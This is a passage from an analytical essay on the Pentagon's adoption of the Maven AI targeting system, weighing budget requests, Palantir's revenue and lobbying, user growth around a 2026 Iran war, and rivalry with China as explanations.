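The 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven, which exceeds the contract ceiling that officials had set for the whole period to 2029. They attributed the increase to the cost of turning a quickly fielded product into a permanent programme. The war may have made such a large request easier to defend, but the rise from 2025 to 2026 came before it.

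Maven is still a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget request. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) sets out a $1.45 trillion request, including $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the services' command systems. Most of that, $46 billion, is for AI infrastructure and depends on a separate spending bill. Maven and a companion system for allocating weapons, the Joint Fires Network, would get $2.3 billion, or 0.16 percent of the request. Critical munitions would get 23 times as much, which shows that the Pentagon is also paying to relieve a shortage that faster targeting would make worse. The difference doesn't show that the Pentagon cares less about decisions than about missiles, because software costs less.

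### Progress that nobody measured

Maven is now part of a larger Pentagon effort to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services. The effort began in 2019, partly because officials worried that most units lacked the data to identify a large number of targets and act on them quickly. In many operations centres, analysts still read data from one screen and typed it into another system, a practice known as "swivel chair" analysis.

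The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the effort in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). It found that, six years in, the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment or tracking progress towards its goals, and the services were working largely in isolation. The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now considered this unrealistic and unhelpful. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for the effort in 2025 alone.

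We might expect a buyer whose main aim was speed to time its staff before and after each purchase. The lack of measurement fits the careers-and-budgets motive, in which people benefit from starting a programme whatever its results. But organisations often fail to measure things they sincerely want, and the auditors were assessing the whole effort rather than Maven. Maven's supporters could cite exercise results, above all the claim that 20 people had matched a staff of 2,000. The cycle-time measures that Hegseth ordered nine months after the audit could provide better evidence, if the Pentagon publishes them.

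### What the sellers gained

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a critical report from New York University's Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, traces the growth of the companies that sell these tools. Palantir's annual defence revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025. The company spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice as much as in 2020. If Congress approves the 2027 request and most of the Maven money goes to Palantir, Maven alone would bring in more than all of the company's defence work did in 2025.

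Sellers and generals also make the same argument. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, has said the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China, and he blames regulation and bureaucracy. In 2025 the Army made him and three executives from other technology companies lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies. A policy paper that cites the Chinese threat could therefore reflect a real fear of China, a successful sales campaign or both, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

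The Pentagon's response to losing suppliers is more informative. Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the Pentagon soon turned to Palantir. In 2026, according to CSIS, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Anthropic's Claude from their Pentagon work and made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to use their technology on classified networks. A purchase that depended mainly on one company's salesmanship would probably have ended when that company left. Toh and Ayoub also note that Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and had 84 times Palantir's defence revenue. Lobbying may help explain which company won and how much it charges, but it is a weaker explanation for why the Pentagon wanted such a product at all.

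That could change as Palantir becomes harder to replace. A former senior defence official, who described Stanley's public demonstration as an "extended Palantir commercial", told DefenseScoop that making Maven the military's main command platform would lock the company in for a decade. Hegseth's January memorandum requires systems built from replaceable parts, which should reduce the risk if programme managers enforce it. If they don't, the Pentagon may keep paying Palantir because switching suppliers would cost too much, and later purchases would be weak evidence that it still wanted more speed.

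### Growth before and after the Iran war

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, attributed Maven's spread to success in war. "Everybody wants this," he said in September 2026, as Harper reported, adding that people rush to join once they see what it can do. Maven's users had increased from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000.

The number of Maven users had been rising at least as fast before the war. CSIS cites a reported figure of more than 20,000 in May 2025. By January 2026 the total was about 2.5 times as large, and over the next eight months, which included the war, it roughly doubled. At the earlier rate, Maven would have had about 125,000 users by September. The figures are rounded, so the two rates could be the same, but they show no sign that the war sped up adoption.

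Limits on licences may have hidden some of the demand. Until October 2026, only certain Marine Corps commands could use Maven, and only on a network for secret information. Terrill reports that a new agreement opened it to the whole service. About 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer.

Orders from senior leaders also affect the usage figures. In January 2026 Hegseth made measures of usage and "mission impact" the main basis for deciding which AI projects to fund. He also told budget reviewers to re-examine funding for exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. After that, a commander might sign up staff to move faster or simply to protect a budget, and a count of users doesn't show which.

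The growth before January 2026 is better evidence that people wanted the software. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing "because people like it". She doubted it would have spread so quickly if the Pentagon had made it a formal programme earlier, because it benefited from having very little structure. This counts against the idea that careers and budgets drove adoption, at least in the early years.

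An officer might welcome Maven because it reduces paperwork, however, rather than because it speeds up strikes. The Marine Corps uses it to replace a manual process for filing situation reports. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the AI chief lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses, and says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael similarly argued that AI supports both efficiency and warfighting.

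### What officers would accept

The experiments described earlier give some idea of what makes officers accept these tools. West Point cadets cared about an adviser's test record, and Israeli personnel were reluctant to act on intelligence from software, but not when it included more detail.

Those results concern single recommendations. An officer could distrust a recommendation from software and still want the software for the unit, especially if the unit mostly uses it to collect data. The results also suggest that officers care about reliability and detail, neither of which necessarily makes a decision faster.

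Senior leaders' enthusiasm is a poor guide to what their subordinates think. There are three million civilian and military personnel, according to Hegseth's memorandum, so 100,000 users are about 3 percent of the workforce. Most of the rest have no reason to plan a strike, but the users' views are still unlikely to be typical, because many of them asked for access.

A survey could test the demand account directly by asking officers to choose between a tool that halves the time to approve a target and one that takes as long as now but catches more errors. If most chose the faster tool even for fixed targets, that would be strong evidence of a demand for speed itself. The researchers could also tell half the officers that China had a similar tool and see whether more of that half chose the faster one. The difference between the two halves would measure the effect of rivalry, at least on what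 officers say they want.

### China and America's allies

American documents can show at most that the United States is responding to its rivals, but a race requires each side to respond to the other. Work's statements show that Chinese and Russian advances worried him, but not why China's military wants AI. The idea of a battlefield "singularity" shows that some Chinese scholars have thought about speed, but their forecasts don't establish what the military is buying.

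Chinese procurement records would be more useful. If China were responding to the United States, its requests for targeting and planning software should refer to American systems and increase after American advances. If its main problem were slow or inexperienced staff, it would want such tools even without an American programme. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its commanders have much less recent combat experience than American ones. Articles by Chinese officers who doubt the technology would also help, because a military that distrusts its software is likely to adopt it slowly even if its leaders want to race. American officials have little reason to draw attention to such doubts when they are asking for money.

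Allies also want to stay compatible with the United States. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users. An ally that expects to fight under an American-led headquarters needs to see the same map, whatever it thinks about speed. Compatibility would be a practical concern for Britain, whose officers ran some shifts in the American-led air operations centre in 2003. Work told Eliason that the Third Offset was "extremely coalition friendly", because a small country could contribute an algorithm instead of building large forces that it couldn't afford. His argument is about cost and alliance politics rather than speed, but sharing the software could still push allies to decide faster, because an ally that takes a day to approve its part of a plan would hold up everyone else.

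### Heavy use against weaker opponents

The heaviest known use of these tools has been against Islamic State, Hamas and Iran, none of which had comparable AI. That is odd if fear of an equally fast rival drives adoption. Israel's reasons were local, because its air force kept running out of targets in Gaza and would have done so even if no other country had ever built a targeting system.

Defenders of the rivalry explanation reply that these wars are practice for harder ones. Work told Eliason that the same kind of network could be used against extremists, a regional power or a great power, and that a military that could solve the problem of China and Russia could solve any regional problem. Hegseth's memorandum lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among the country's main advantages, and says no other military can replicate it. On this view, drone footage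 from Iraq and Syria helped train models that might one day be used to find Chinese missile launchers.

A simpler answer is that the United States could only use its tools against the opponents it fought, and it has not fought China. American war plans in Work's time covered Iran, North Korea and violent extremists as well as China and Russia. Where a military uses a tool is therefore weak evidence of why it bought the tool, and the tool's design is a better guide.

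In a war with China, unlike these wars, the enemy could attack the networks themselves, which was what worried Work most. Iran lost much of its own communications at the start of the 2026 war and could do little to American ones. Maven is cloud-based and depends on those connections. The 2027 request includes $60 million for a command centre that people with poor connections could use through a web browser, compared with more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven. Other programmes are also meant to survive an attack. The Joint Fires Network, for which the Pentagon requested $24 million in 2026, is meant to be a "resilient" system that allocates weapons "with increased speed and scale", according to HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*. Munoz's *Pentagon budget 2027* reports that the Army has asked for another $3.7 billion for its own command and communications systems.

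These figures are too incomplete to show how much the Pentagon spends to keep its software working under attack. But the Maven request on its own looks more suited to the wars the United States has been fighting, in which the network stays up, than to the one Work described. The practice argument would be more convincing if the Pentagon regularly ran exercises in which staff lost their connection to Maven halfway through and had to keep choosing targets without it.
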